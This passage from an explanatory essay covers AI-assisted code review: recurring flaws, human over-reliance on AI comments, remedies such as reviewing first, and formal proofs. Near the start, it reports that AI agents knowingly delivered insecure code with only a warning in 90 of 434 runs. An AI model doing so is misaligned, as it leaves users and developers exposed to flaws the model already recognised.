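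A model doesn't always fix a risk it recognises, either. In 90 of the 434 runs where an old flaw returned, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. This matters less in review, where the job is to write warnings, as long as someone acts on them.

A second reviewer helps most when they notice different things from the first, as the paired engineers in Hatton's inspections evidently did. A second run of the same model may add less. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that AI authors and reviewers may fail in the same ways if they share training data or come from related models, but its data couldn't show how often this happens.

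### What AI comments do to the human reviewer

Having an AI check the procedural items should give the human reviewer more time for the rest, but in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. They had useful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, such as imprecise comments, but not for overreliance.

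Recent studies at companies mostly measured time and preferences. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had pointed out. Reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The increase disappeared in a second trial, where the tool hid the fixes unless a reviewer opened them. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred an AI review at the start to one they had to ask for, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Neither result shows whether people found more flaws.

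An older experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), does address that question. In it, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. Some started with comments from GPT-4 and others with nothing. Those with AI comments kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and mostly concentrated on the lines it had pointed to. They reported more minor problems, but the number of serious ones did not increase. They saved no time, even when the researchers gave them comments covering every planted problem and told them an AI had written the comments.

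A better model would probably raise more serious issues, and reviewers who accept most of its comments would then report more of them. The danger is in the code it doesn't flag. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 54% of vulnerabilities, the rate for people with a reminder in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, and that the AI's misses are no harder to spot than other flaws:

- The AI flags 60%, and the reviewer still finds 54% of the rest: 60 + 0.54 × 40 = about 82%.
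- The AI flags 60%, and the reviewer now finds only 10% of the rest: 60 + 0.10 × 40 = 64%.
- The AI flags 30%, and the reviewer finds only 10% of the rest: 30 + 0.10 × 70 = 37%.

In the last case, the team would do better without the AI. If its comments distracted people that badly, the AI would have to flag about 49% of the vulnerabilities for the team to do as well as it would alone. None of the studies described here measured these figures together for vulnerabilities, and the 10% is invented.

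People sometimes overlook what a machine fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this from aviation, involving systems that didn't use AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), however, people checked court filings against a set of legal requirements, and those with AI help generally did better than people or the AI working alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from good advice outweighed the losses from bad advice. Checking a filing one requirement at a time is like going through a checklist, so this result is encouraging for procedural items. It is weaker evidence about whether AI helps people find flaws that no requirement mentions.

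Human reviewers seem to be paying less attention, though the cause isn't clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human comments per line of code in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI and 46% for changes that didn't. AI authorship can't be the whole explanation, because the rate fell in both groups.

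One remedy is to have people review the code before they see the AI's comments. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on other AI-assisted decisions in which committing to an answer first reduced over-reliance. Boorman's DO-CONFIRM checklists use a similar order. With this approach, the team would lose any time it hoped to save by letting the AI go first.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. A reviewer can easily check a comment that points to the line with MD5, but may find it harder to check a confident paragraph about why an access rule is safe. Iannone and colleagues found that people choosing between AI-written security fixes favoured those with a clear explanation of how they removed the vulnerability.

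### Replacing an item with a proof

For some items, a team may be able to replace review with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. Such proofs have traditionally taken too much work for most software. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models could greatly reduce that work by writing the proofs as well as the code.

A proof can cover every possible input of a given kind, which no reviewer or ordinary test can do. If it shows that a program never writes past the end of its memory, nobody needs to read the code for that checklist item. But people still have to read the proof's claim and its assumptions. For example, a proof might rule out memory errors only when the program does one thing at a time and its inputs stay below a set size. A team whose product runs several tasks at once, or accepts larger inputs, can't assume the same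 result.

A proof also can't supply a rule that nobody has decided on. Software could prove that the shop's invoice page shows customers only their own invoices, but it couldn't determine whether a company's accountant should also see colleagues' purchases.
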